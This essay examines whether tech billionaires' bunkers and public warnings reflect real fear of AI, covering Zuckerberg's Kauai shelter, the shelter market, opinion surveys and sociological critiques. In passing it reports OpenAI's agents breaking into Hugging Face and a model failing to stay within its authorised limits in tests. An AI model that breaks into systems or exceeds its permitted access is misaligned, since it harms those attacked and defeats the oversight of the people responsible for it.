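Mark Zuckerberg's compound on the Hawaiian island of Kauai is probably the best-known refuge of these years. Guthrie Scrimgeour investigated it for *Wired* in 2023 and got the plans from the local planning department. He said in an interview for The Nerd Reich's *Why Are Silicon Valley’s Utopians Prepping for Collapse?* that a tunnel connects the two main houses and branches off to a 5,000-square-foot underground shelter with living space, a mechanical room and an escape hatch at the top of a ladder.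 Fortune reported that when a Bloomberg interviewer asked Zuckerberg whether it was a doomsday bunker, he called it "a little shelter" and compared it to a basement.

Ron Hubbard, owner of the Texas company Atlas Survival Shelters, says he designed the Kauai shelter and that it is smaller than people think. He told Baxter, in *Apocalypse now?*, that it covers about 2,000 square feet, cost $2 million at most, and is labeled a storm shelter on the drawings. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but wanted to correct press estimates that it cost more than $50 million. The label may not reflect the shelter's purpose, because it is hard to get permission for anything called a bunker. But a storm shelter is plausible on Kauai, since a hurricane wrecked much of the island in 1992.

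The AI boom cannot have prompted Zuckerberg's building plans, though he may have changed them since. Hubbard was speaking in 2025, about six years after the job, so he must have drawn up the design around 2019. According to blue News' *Wie sich die Tech-Milliardäre auf den Weltuntergang vorbereiten*, work on the estate goes back to 2014. Ynet's *Silicon Valley billionaires prepare for doomsday with secret bunkers and luxury compounds* reports that Zuckerberg asked in 2016 to replace four houses in Palo Alto, California, with new ones that had large basements, which the neighbours called bunkers.

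Even if Zuckerberg definitely had a bunker, it would be little evidence of how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. By the earlier insurance calculation, a $2 million shelter would be worth buying for someone with $200 billion if the chance of needing it was above one in 50,000.

Sam Altman, who listed his guns, gold and gas masks in 2016, has since said that he has well-reinforced concrete basements. Exame (2026) reports that he named armed conflict as the recent reason for thinking harder about the subject. He did not name AI, although he runs the company that released ChatGPT.

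The one well-attested remark that directly connects a bunker with AI came from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), he told colleagues in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," a line that *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Dupré, 2025) repeats. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system at least as capable as people across most intellectual work. In Hao's account, Sutskever said governments would want the technology so badly that the scientists behind it would need protection, though entering the bunker would be optional. The danger he described was what governments might do to get AGI. The shelter was meant for a company's staff, and nobody is known to have built it.

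blue News reports that Peter Thiel paid $12 million for another foreign home, a villa in Buenos Aires that the *New York Times* described as a "Plan B", and that he is said to have bought property in Uruguay too. Thiel has also often spoken about the apocalypse. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*, reports that he connects it with the "end of modernity" and cites the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as an example. According to *Der Spiegel* (Ziua News, 2026), a Romanian summary of the German magazine's cover story on technology billionaires, he argued in private lectures that attempts to limit AI could lead to a dictatorship. His stated fear is therefore of the people who want to restrain the technology. A villa in Argentina would be a reasonable precaution against a hostile national government, but not against a worldwide one.

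*I miliardari della tecnologia costruiscono bunker, per paura delle loro stesse creazioni* (Abgottspon, 2026) reports Douglas Rushkoff's claim that the founder of a successful social media platform feared AI itself and was deleting every trace of himself from the internet, in case a future AI took something he had written as hostile. When Rushkoff objected that an all-knowing machine would hardly need old posts to work out what the man thought of it, the founder swore at him. Rushkoff did not name the founder, and deleting posts requires little sacrifice from a billionaire. In the same conversation, Rushkoff mentioned bunkers with trenches to keep out attackers, presumably human ones. He also told Baxter that the bunker builders had recently turned to AI as a means of escape, hoping to upload their minds to computers.

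Press reports often draw stronger conclusions than this evidence supports. Harrison Dupré, summarising a BBC report of October 2025, wrote that AI was making some technology billionaires more paranoid than ever. Her examples of preparation were Zuckerberg's compound, Thiel's New Zealand passport and Altman's supplies, all of which predate ChatGPT. She said the supplies were for an "AI-inflicted armageddon", although the disaster Altman had explained most fully was a man-made virus.

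*Der Spiegel* put the subject on its cover in November 2026, with a headline that UA.News' *Tech Billionaires Are Shaping a New World Order* translates as "Artificial Intelligence Dictators". Omni's *AI-miljardärer tycks vänta på jordens undergång* quotes, in Swedish, the magazine's description of the billionaires as a "handful of cowboys" preparing for a possible end of civilisation. Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* (2026) gives the refuges the magazine listed, most of them already known: the Kauai compound, Altman's list from 2016, Thiel's properties abroad and Elon Musk's plans for Mars. Life.ru also reports that AI companies have modelled a cyberattack that would shut down banks, the internet, power stations and water supplies at once. Hospitals and banks do this kind of contingency planning too.

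No refuge built since late 2022 is publicly known to have been a response to AI. One may well exist, since owners hide their refuges and may also hide their reasons for building them.

### What is on sale

Developers have become more ambitious. The American firm SAFE (Strategically Armored & Fortified Environments) announced an underground club called Aerie for 2026. Exame reports plans for 625 members, suites of up to 1,858 square metres and a total budget of $300 million. That is $480,000 per member, so most members would presumably get much less space than the maximum. The membership figure is the club's capacity, so it doesn't show how many people have joined.

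Oppidum, a maker of luxury bunkers, sells a model called the Futurist from €7.5 million. Its top version costs $40 million and has a vault for works of art. RTÉ's *Bunker Mentality* gives a range of about $10 million to $100 million for the company's work. At the other end of the market, Fortitude Ranch in West Virginia charges between $2,000 and $20,000 to join, plus $1,000 per person to shelter there in a disaster. In South Dakota, the Vivos Group runs xPoint, a settlement of 575 bunkers that each hold 10 to 24 people. A family with a good salary could afford a place in some of these cheaper shelters, so they are not evidence about billionaires.

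Nothing in the advertised designs is specific to AI. Air filters, decontamination rooms, generators and steel doors would protect people against fallout, germs, power cuts and intruders, as they do in the Kansas silo that Larry Hall finished in 2012. The buyers may not fear AI, or builders may have no feature to sell that would protect against it.

Rich people also buy fortified rooms because they fear crime. Jon and Eva Harris, who run the company Fortified Estates, told Baxter that their clients want to be able to sit out an organised burglary. Many live in expensive houses close to poor districts. Jon Harris compared the rooms to a sports car or an expensive watch, except that they might save the owner's life. RTÉ similarly says that billionaires have to worry about kidnappers every day.

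### When demand rose

Hubbard is the person most often quoted on demand for bunkers. His company makes shelters in Sulphur Springs, Texas, and he says business was quiet for a few years before 2020 and has boomed since. He says his phone rang every thirty seconds after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

In March 2026, just after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Hubbard told *The Telegraph* that orders had risen tenfold, according to The New Republic's *Trump Officials Are Suddenly Buying Doomsday Bunkers* (2026). The fact-checking site Snopes described the rise as one in inquiries, which may not lead to sales. Hubbard also forecast that his sales, then about $2 million a month, might reach $50 million the next month. No later figure is known to confirm this 25-fold rise.

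Hubbard's descriptions of his customers are hard to reconcile. He told Baxter that nearly all of them were very wealthy, especially technology billionaires, but told *The Telegraph* that most were "Christian, conservative CEOs". Barron (2026) reports in *Fears of World War III Boost Man's Bunker Business* that the company makes hundreds of bunkers a year, with prices starting at about $20,000. If it makes 200 a year, sales of $2 million a month give an average price of $120,000. Some buyers may be billionaires, but the typical buyer is probably a prosperous family.

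Hubbard said that two members of President Trump's cabinet were also customers, and that one had texted to ask when his bunker would be ready. If true, this is a rare case of people who run a government paying for their own protection. Hubbard did not name them, and the publicity was useful to him because he had just opened an office in Dubai.

In November 2026 he reported another rise in sales, this time after the midterm elections. A social media post reproduced by Vesti.bg quotes him as explaining that he was a conservative Christian who supported Trump, and that "we feel like we lost our country". A seller might invent the rise, but he would have little reason to invent that explanation, and it fits the disorder account.

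Other sellers reported more interest that month. Curran and Cameron (2026), in *Outages spark demand for homes with bunkers*, link this interest to two weeks in which Microsoft services failed, hackers planted malicious code on 178 websites, and American aviation officials grounded aircraft for more than four hours. The co-founder of Survival Realty, a website for remote properties, told them that without the internet people could not buy food or petrol. Naomi Corbi, SAFE's director of operations, said customers were asking about infrastructure failures, cyberattacks and civil unrest. An estate agent in New Jersey said buyers of a house with a wartime bunker mainly wanted to know whether they could live there without mains power.

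This is a fear that existing systems will stop working, rather than a fear of technology itself. People had a similar worry before the year 2000, as did an unnamed technology executive who spoke to Osnos in 2016. This fear predates the outages. In late October the British government had advised households to keep emergency supplies, and right-wing American commentators treated the advice as a sign of something worse. Raw Story's *MAGA star pushing doomsday prep as midterm apocalypse fever spreads* (2026) describes how the alarm grew after a news report that the Pentagon wanted its domestic bases to be able to run for ninety days on their own. One commentator forecast nuclear war, another up to twenty days of darkness, and a third an AI-driven cyberattack. *Gun Store Says Sales Are Surging Over 90-Day Blackout Rumor* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by 9 November a gun shop was claiming a surge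 in sales because of a rumoured ninety-day blackout.

The election, the rumours and the outages came within a few weeks of each other, during the war that had begun early in the year, so sales figures for that month could not separate their effects even if the sellers published any. The commentators predicted different disasters, which fits the borrowed-scenario account, but recommended buying much the same things. Raw Story adds that some of them earn money from companies that sell survival goods. Vice-President JD Vance said that many of his friends had asked whether they should build a bunker or store food, and that he told them no.

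| Date | Event | What shelter sellers reported |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine | Constant calls to Hubbard |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | No known jump |
| Early 2026 | War with Iran begins | Tenfold rise, according to Hubbard |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into the AI company Hugging Face | No known jump |
| September 2026 | AI researchers' warnings of extinction reach a mass audience | No known jump |
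| November 2026 | Midterm elections, outages, blackout rumours | Rises at Atlas, SAFE and Survival Realty |

The pattern points to war and politics more than AI, but Hubbard's business is a poor guide to fear of AI. He told Baxter that 99 per cent of his clients were strong Christians and that he hardly ever sold to Democrats. He advertises on hundreds of Texas billboards and has promoted his bunkers at Mar-a-Lago. An AI researcher in San Francisco who wanted a shelter might never call him. Journalists also ring shelter sellers when a war starts, and may not think to ask them about a new chatbot.

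Prices would be better evidence than sellers' impressions. In the late 1990s an estate agent offered disused missile complexes for under $2 million each. Consumer prices had roughly doubled by November 2026, when Survival Realty listed one in Washington State for $1.245 million. These are asking prices for different sites in different condition, so they prove very little, but they show no sign that buyers have bid up prices.

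### Whether the rich are more afraid

Surveys suggest that richer people are, if anything, less likely to expect the end of the world. In 2012 the polling company Ipsos questioned 16,262 people in 21 countries, and 14 per cent agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. The proportion was 22 per cent in the United States and Turkey and 6 per cent in France. People with lower incomes or less education were more likely to agree, and so were people under 35.

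The Pew Research Center asked 10,156 American adults in April 2022 whether humanity was living in the end times, and 39 per cent said yes. College graduates were less likely to say so than people without degrees. The question has a religious meaning for many Christians, some of whom look forward to the return of Christ, so a yes does not necessarily indicate fear. Neither survey could measure billionaires' views, because a random sample of ten thousand people will rarely include one.

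Preparing for disaster is not mainly a habit of the rich. RTÉ cites an estimate by the US emergency agency FEMA that 20 million Americans consider themselves preppers. Many of them live in places with hurricanes or wildfires and have only stored food and batteries.

The best-known poll of powerful people about AI comes from a Yale University meeting of chief executives in June 2023. Of the 119 who answered, 8 per cent said that AI could destroy humanity within five years and another 34 per cent said within ten. The remaining 58 per cent said that this could never happen and that they were not worried. Newspapers accurately reported that 42 per cent of chief executives thought AI could destroy humanity, but the figure is easy to misread because the executives did not say how likely they thought this was.

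In answer to a separate question, 58 per cent of the executives said that concern about an AI catastrophe was not overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16 per cent said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the concern was not overstated. They may have been thinking of a catastrophe short of extinction, or they may have answered quickly.

A month before the poll of chief executives, Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,415 American adults online, and 61 per cent thought that AI could threaten humanity's future. Their question was looser, because it had no ten-year limit and because something can threaten humanity without destroying it. Still, the two polls give no reason to think that chief executives were more frightened than the public.

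The World Economic Forum's yearly risk report has a longer record, though its respondents are not chosen for their wealth. Its charts of the risks they thought most likely go back to 2007, when the failure of critical information networks ranked first. A collapse in asset prices ranked first from 2008 to 2010, severe income disparity from 2012 to 2014, and extreme weather from 2017 onwards. The rankings tended to follow recent news. Respondents put a financial risk first as soon as the banks were in trouble, though they had chosen a technological one in 2007, a year without any great technological disaster.

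The main list did not include AI as a separate risk until the 2024 report. By then, the Forum had stopped asking how likely each risk was and was asking how severe it would be over the next two and ten years.

| Report | Rank of harm from AI over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 30th | 5th |

AI systems improved greatly between the first and last of these surveys, but the respondents' views hardly changed. They regard AI as a serious danger for the 2030s and a minor one for the next two years. In the 2026 report, their greatest concern for the next two years was economic conflict between states. The survey's category for AI, "adverse outcomes", is broad and includes unemployment and faulty medical software as well as extinction. False information, which AI can make cheaper to produce, is a separate category and ranks far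 higher in the short term.

The rich as a whole do not appear to be more fearful than other people. The very rich might be, but nobody has surveyed them. People who build AI might be too, and they have lately been unusually open about their fears.

### Fear for everyone

Someone who thinks that AI may kill everyone has little reason to buy a bunker. If a $5 million refuge would save its owner in only one AI catastrophe out of 200, the billionaire's break-even probability rises from 1 per cent to 200 per cent, so he would be right not to buy even if he were sure that disaster was coming. Buying a refuge can therefore be evidence that people fear for themselves in a catastrophe that would leave survivors. Evidence that they fear everyone will die has to come from what they say and what they give up to prevent it.

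In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes his statement that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* reports that it received 164.8 million views. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, he left before his shares in the company had vested, so resigning probably cost him a lot of money.

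Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems do what their developers intend, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* adds that he thought the risk from current models was low but worried about much more capable systems that AI would help to build. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

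Marks has come as close as anyone to saying that fear of AI rises with rank, but he was giving only his own impression of the people around him. Senior staff know more than junior staff, but they are also richer. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, so the company's most senior people were worried before it existed. Even if Marks is right, his remark doesn't show that either knowledge or money causes the fear.

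These statements may have been costly too. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that Hubinger's warning might complicate the sale. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, however, suspected that some of the talk was marketing. The share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Claude maker warns that advanced AI could be a 'catastrophic' threat*. This is weaker evidence of fear than it looks, because companies list every danger they can think of in case investors sue over one that was left out.

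Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down in an essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Altman and Musk endorsed it, and Exame reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Letting evaluators in is inconvenient but does not oblige a company to slow down. AI employees also published a letter that year, "Pacing the Frontier". Signing a letter is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, though criticising one's own industry can still damage a career.

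In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, after another incident, it said it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

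Because delays like these are expensive for a company whose rivals are still releasing models, they are better evidence of concern than any essay, but the concern need not be about extinction. By September a senator was investigating OpenAI over the break-in, and a company that feared lawsuits, regulation or the loss of its customers would also have stopped to make repairs. The delays were also institutional decisions, so they do not show what any one executive fears.

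Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger of AI but went on building it because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Rich people who buy farms in New Zealand instead of paying together for better public services face a similar problem. Amodei's second and third steps are meant to avoid this problem among AI companies, since a slowdown that every company joins puts none at a disadvantage.

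Altman has said that he thinks about his basements because of armed conflict, and they might well protect his family in an air raid. His company has also delayed a product as a precaution against AI, and any benefit from that delay would extend equally to people without basements.

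## Sociological explanations of AI doomsday concern

When people who build AI warn that it may kill everyone, some social scientists look for causes other than the danger itself. They have explained the warnings as moral panic, commercial hype, religion in technical language, and the anxiety of people used to dominating others. Most people who give these warnings have no known bunker, so the explanations concern people's statements more than their purchases. They must also account for university researchers, junior employees and members of the public, many of whom worry about AI but have no ownership stake in it.

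### Moral panic

In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), the sociologist Stanley Cohen used "moral panic" to mean a surge of alarm in which people come to treat a group or thing as a threat to society's values. He studied the national alarm that followed Easter 1964, when bored young people scuffled, broke some windows and wrecked a few beach huts in Clacton, a seaside town in eastern England.

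*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes Stanley Cohen's model of moral panic as a sequence. The press exaggerates a fairly minor incident. Politicians and other public figures, whom sociologists call moral entrepreneurs, condemn the culprits as a danger to society's values. Experts then offer diagnoses and remedies, and the authorities respond with harsher punishments, more surveillance or new laws, which often outlast the alarm. The target, or "folk devil", is usually a group with little power. Blaming it unites everyone else and distracts them from the deeper problems that made them anxious.

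Luccioni and LaCroix argue that AI inverts this model. The chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are raising the alarm about technology they make themselves. The target is an imagined, superhuman version of their own software, not a weak group of people. The alarm helps the companies because saying that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is very powerful. The companies can then ask for more capital, more electricity and looser environmental rules to build it before China does.

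Luccioni and LaCroix think the vagueness of the term "AI" makes this easier, since it covers both a small program that looks for breast cancer and a hypothetical superintelligence. Protesters' targets are similarly varied, and posters at demonstrations have shown killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use.

Luccioni and LaCroix support their argument with headlines, public statements and examples. By their definition, a moral panic requires outrage far greater than the harm, so nobody can show that concern about a future danger is a moral panic without first estimating the danger. Similarly, nobody can show that an elite panicked without knowing what it had reason to fear.

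Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, who turned Cohen's idea of moral panic into a list of criteria in 1994, held that a panic erupts suddenly and soon subsides. American worry about AI rose suddenly but had not subsided by 2025. The Pew Research Center found that 38 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in December 2022, 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, and about half in 2025. Pew's question covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction, so it cannot show how long the fear of extinction has lasted.

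Luccioni and LaCroix also claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as pollution, surveillance and the use of artists' work without permission. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a similar claim in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Reading one text is different from following years of news coverage, but Luccioni and LaCroix's own examples also suggest that people can worry about both. In 2026, when warnings of extinction reached a mass audience, San Francisco, New York State and Thailand all halted the building of data centres, at least temporarily, and data centres became an issue in the American midterm elections.

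The two researchers are more convincing about blame. They argue that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, talk of "rogue" AI made a company's security failure look like odd behaviour by a machine. But OpenAI could have been careless and also built agents that did things it did not intend.

The moral panic explanation fails if the alarm lasts or turns out to be proportionate to the danger. Its defenders could then drop the word "panic" and still claim that AI companies benefit from fear of their products.

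### Commercial interest

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) developed the commercial explanation in most detail in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Ordinary hype promises something soon, and people lose interest if it does not arrive. He defines "deep hype" as a promise to transform civilisation at an uncertain future date, which is almost impossible to check now. Researchers do not agree on what AGI is, what it would be used for or how it would make money. In his view, this vagueness lets companies keep raising funds without ever clearly failing.

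Fear plays the same role as hope in this theory. Belsunces Gonçalves borrows the term "wishful worries" from the historian David Brock for imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems. They are wishful because they assume that the technology will work. Someone who asks how to control a superintelligence assumes that a company can build one, and an investor may take the warning as a reason to invest.

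He points to the money that AGI has attracted. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Between these deals, Sam Altman warned the US Senate about the dangers of AI. Another of Altman's ventures, Worldcoin, offered an identity system for a world full of AI, so he stood to profit both from AI and from a proposed remedy for the problems it causes.

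These facts show that Altman had a motive to exaggerate, but they do not show that his warnings brought in the money. Investors could see for themselves that ChatGPT was popular. Some of the promises can also be checked, because they include dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, and Dario Amodei said in 2024 that it could arrive as early as 2026.

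Other critics are less sure that self-interest is the whole explanation. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* observes that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are building the systems they warn against. Connolly (2024), in *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis*, suggests that executives may be performing "AI crisis theatre" when they warn about AI while continuing to sell it. But he also suggests that some may believe in longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a central moral duty. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes the AI field's long habit of making bold claims to opportunism, but also to vague theories and the worldviews of the people involved.

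Warnings might also help a company by encouraging laws that its smaller rivals cannot afford to obey. A safety law that cost every developer $20 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion, but would cost a company that takes in $10 million twice its revenue. The large company could support such a law out of self-interest. In 2024, however, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. If critics reply that large companies want only the rules they help to write, their theory fits both support for a law and opposition to it.

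A financial stake in AI does not reliably make people sound alarmed. Belsunces Gonçalves himself notes that the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel oppose regulation or are sceptical of it. Andreessen has written that slowing AI down would cause deaths. He and Altman both profit from AI, so their financial interests cannot explain why Altman talks about extinction and Andreessen does not.

Some people warned about AI when they had no AI product to sell. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 1950 that people had to keep control of technology designed to work without it. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 at 75 and said he wanted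 to speak freely about AI's dangers. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, called for everyone to stop developing it, which would hurt AI companies' business.

Other people risked their own money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take them, but he could not have known that it would. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026 and OpenAI's product delays that year also seem to have been expensive, though a company may delay a product to avoid lawsuits.

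Defenders of the commercial explanation can reply that people also want attention, research grants and donations, and many AI safety organisations do depend on donors who are worried about AI. But academics' interests can also make them less worried. Connolly thinks this may be partly true of university computer scientists, because progress in AI brings them prestige and grants. If any benefit counts as an interest, then interests can explain every opinion about AI, so critics need to say in advance which interests should produce which opinions.

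Commercial interest may explain why executives repeat their warnings and why newspapers report them so widely, but it is a less convincing explanation for why people came to believe them.

### Religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, named a genre of popular science "Apocalyptic AI" and published a book of that title in 2010. *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”, or The Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (Ali, 2019) quotes his account at length. Researchers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had promised that intelligent machines would create a paradise, and that people would later have to copy their minds into machines to survive. Geraci thought these promises were almost identical to those of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, believers feel out of place in a corrupt world and expect a better one to replace it soon, where they will have purified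 bodies. The AI version treats mind and machine as good, and biology and the body as bad.

Most of this is hope rather than fear, but Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends the comparison to people who expect AI to destroy humanity. He finds the same six stages in both kinds of story.

| Stage | In religious and other stories of the end | In stories about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | People are unhappy with a corrupt world | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
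| Prophecy | Someone warns of a cataclysm | AI will surpass human intelligence |
| Tribulation | Famine, war or collapse leaves mainly the worthy | Workers lose their jobs and society is upended |
| Existential risk | Humanity's survival is in doubt | A misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone |
| Intervention | God, or a late discovery, saves humanity | Researchers work out how to align AI with human values |
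| Utopia | A just and peaceful age begins | Abundance, life on other planets, digital immortality |

Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. He concludes that warnings about AI matter more as an expression of old, repressed anxieties than for policy.

Stories that follow this pattern can have different origins. Thelot illustrates the later stages with an asteroid that scientists deflect at the last second, and asteroids do hit the Earth. The Y2K computer fault also had a warning, a date and engineers who fixed it, but programmers found it by reading code. Anyone who describes a serious danger and a way to avoid it will probably tell a story with several of Thelot's stages. Critics may also notice the texts that fit the pattern and overlook duller ones that don't.

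Scholars who study manuscripts treat a shared odd mistake as better evidence of copying than shared correct text. Similarly, a religious idea in writing about AI more strongly suggests religious influence if the technical argument does not need it. Personal immortality is a good candidate, because a machine could become cleverer than people without anyone being able to copy a mind into it. This supports Geraci's account of the promised paradise. The fear of extinction has fewer such features, and it lacks the worthy survivors of the religious tribulation because AI would kill everybody.

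The religious pattern does not explain, for example, why Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI, because it could fit him both before and after the change. Arc reports that in 1998 he declared that he put loyalty to humanity second to loyalty to the Singularity, the moment when technological change becomes too fast to follow. He founded an institute in 2000 to help bring the Singularity about, and later decided that AI might destroy humanity.

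Writers may also have taken their ideas from novels. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) document that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei admire Iain M. Banks, whose Culture novels describe a rich society run by mostly kindly superintelligent machines. Boucher and McAvan do not claim that the novels determine what these men do. The novels also give readers more reason to hope than to fear.

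If the fear comes from Jewish and Christian tradition, it should be rarer among people from other traditions. In May 2023, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng, two prominent Chinese AI researchers, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their signatures show that the argument can persuade people who grew up outside those traditions, though the two may have taken the idea from Western colleagues and may not represent Chinese researchers in general.

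A more cautious version of the religious explanation is that the old apocalyptic pattern determines which warnings people remember. An editor may prefer a story with a prophet and a final battle to one about faulty medical software. This could be true however dangerous AI actually is, and it would explain the public's fears better than those of researchers.

### Status

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, linked the fear to social position in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a New York Times article from June 2016. She argued that alarm about superintelligence distracted from the real problem, discrimination by existing systems. She wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an artificial "apex predator", while people who already faced prejudice had more immediate threats to worry about.

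*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) connects fear of superintelligence with the habit of equating intelligence with dominance, which it traces through intelligence testing, eugenics and colonialism. On this account, people who believe they rule because they are clever have a reason to expect a cleverer machine to rule them. This is plausible, but a person could also reach that conclusion by noticing that humans control the fate of gorillas.

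Syed Mustafa Ali, who works on computing and race at the Open University, uses the term "White Crisis" for periods when growing challenges from non-white people make white people anxious about their dominance. He argues that Europeans originally defined what was human by ranking colonised peoples below themselves. As those peoples claimed equality, he says, some Westerners turned to transhumanism, the project of using technology to surpass human limits. This created a new rank above the human, so the old hierarchy could survive. In Ali's view, warnings about existential risk from AI are part of the same effort and cast a mostly white group as humanity's saviours.

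Ali supports this with a long history of Christian hostility to Islam, from the Crusades to Columbus, who hoped to free Jerusalem. He says the people who now write about apocalyptic AI are overwhelmingly white, male and Western. He gives no figures in the article, but mentions a 2017 issue of *WIRED* that pictured six "guardians" of the Earth, all white Europeans. He acknowledges that White Crisis contributes to transhumanism but is not its only cause, and that the strategy he describes may be merely rhetorical. In *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024), he develops the same critique as a question of political theology.

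The race and sex of people who worry about AI prove little about why they worry without a comparison group. Most Western AI researchers are men, so most of the worried ones will be men even if sex has no effect. A useful study would compare worried researchers with unworried ones in similar jobs. *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, criticises an analysis that found white men prominent both among people who expected a wonderful Singularity and among people who expected a terrible one. If white men are prominent in both groups, being a white man does not explain why somebody is afraid.

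Research on other dangers counts against Crawford and Ali's status account. In a survey of about 1,500 Americans, James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz found in 1994 that white men rated health and environmental risks lower than women and non-white men did. Women have also tended to be more worried about AI than men in Pew's surveys, which weakens the possible reply that AI is an exception because it threatens people's rank and pollution does not. The account might still be right about a few billionaires, since surveys of the public rarely include them.

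Crawford's point about attention is easier to defend. Rich people can publicise their fears more easily than someone who was refused a job because of a faulty program. Their status may therefore affect which dangers governments and newspapers discuss, even if it does not make rich people more afraid.

### When concern rose, and among whom

The four accounts make different predictions, though their authors seldom state them this precisely.

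| Account | When concern should rise | Who should express most concern | Evidence it has trouble explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral panic | After a publicised incident, before fading | People who follow the news | American concern stayed near half from 2023 to 2025 |
| Commercial interest | When companies need money or face new laws | Owners and executives | Warnings from Wiener and Yudkowsky, costly resignations |
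| Religion | At no particular time | People from Jewish or Christian cultures | Chinese researchers' warnings, Yudkowsky's change of mind |
| Status | When a dominant group feels challenged | Rich white men | Greater concern among women |

Religious tradition changes too slowly to explain why public concern jumped in 2023. Ali dates a return of White Crisis to around 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and Donald Trump won the presidency. But Pew's measure of concern hardly changed between 2021 and 2022 and then rose by 14 percentage points in less than a year.

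The other two accounts fit that year better. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft's investment followed in January. In March OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and critics published an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. Altman testified to the Senate in May. Press coverage, investment and warnings all increased within about six months, so the dates cannot show which of them frightened the public. People may also simply have been surprised by what the new chatbots could do when they tried them.

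Surveys of AI researchers predate the chatbot boom. Katja Grace and her colleagues asked people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences how likely advanced AI was to have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5 per cent in 2016 and still 5 per cent in 2022 and 2023. Most of the researchers they contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the question. OpenAI was less than a year old in 2016 and had no commercial product, so an advertising campaign for chatbots cannot explain that year's result.

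The commercial account explains concern among AI company employees less well, because their shares give them a reason to keep quiet. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI, publicly asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without punishment. Several signed anonymously, so they gained no fame from it. Religion and status don't explain well why they were worried when colleagues of similar background were not. Some may have been worried before they were hired, since people who fear AI have a reason to work on making it safer.

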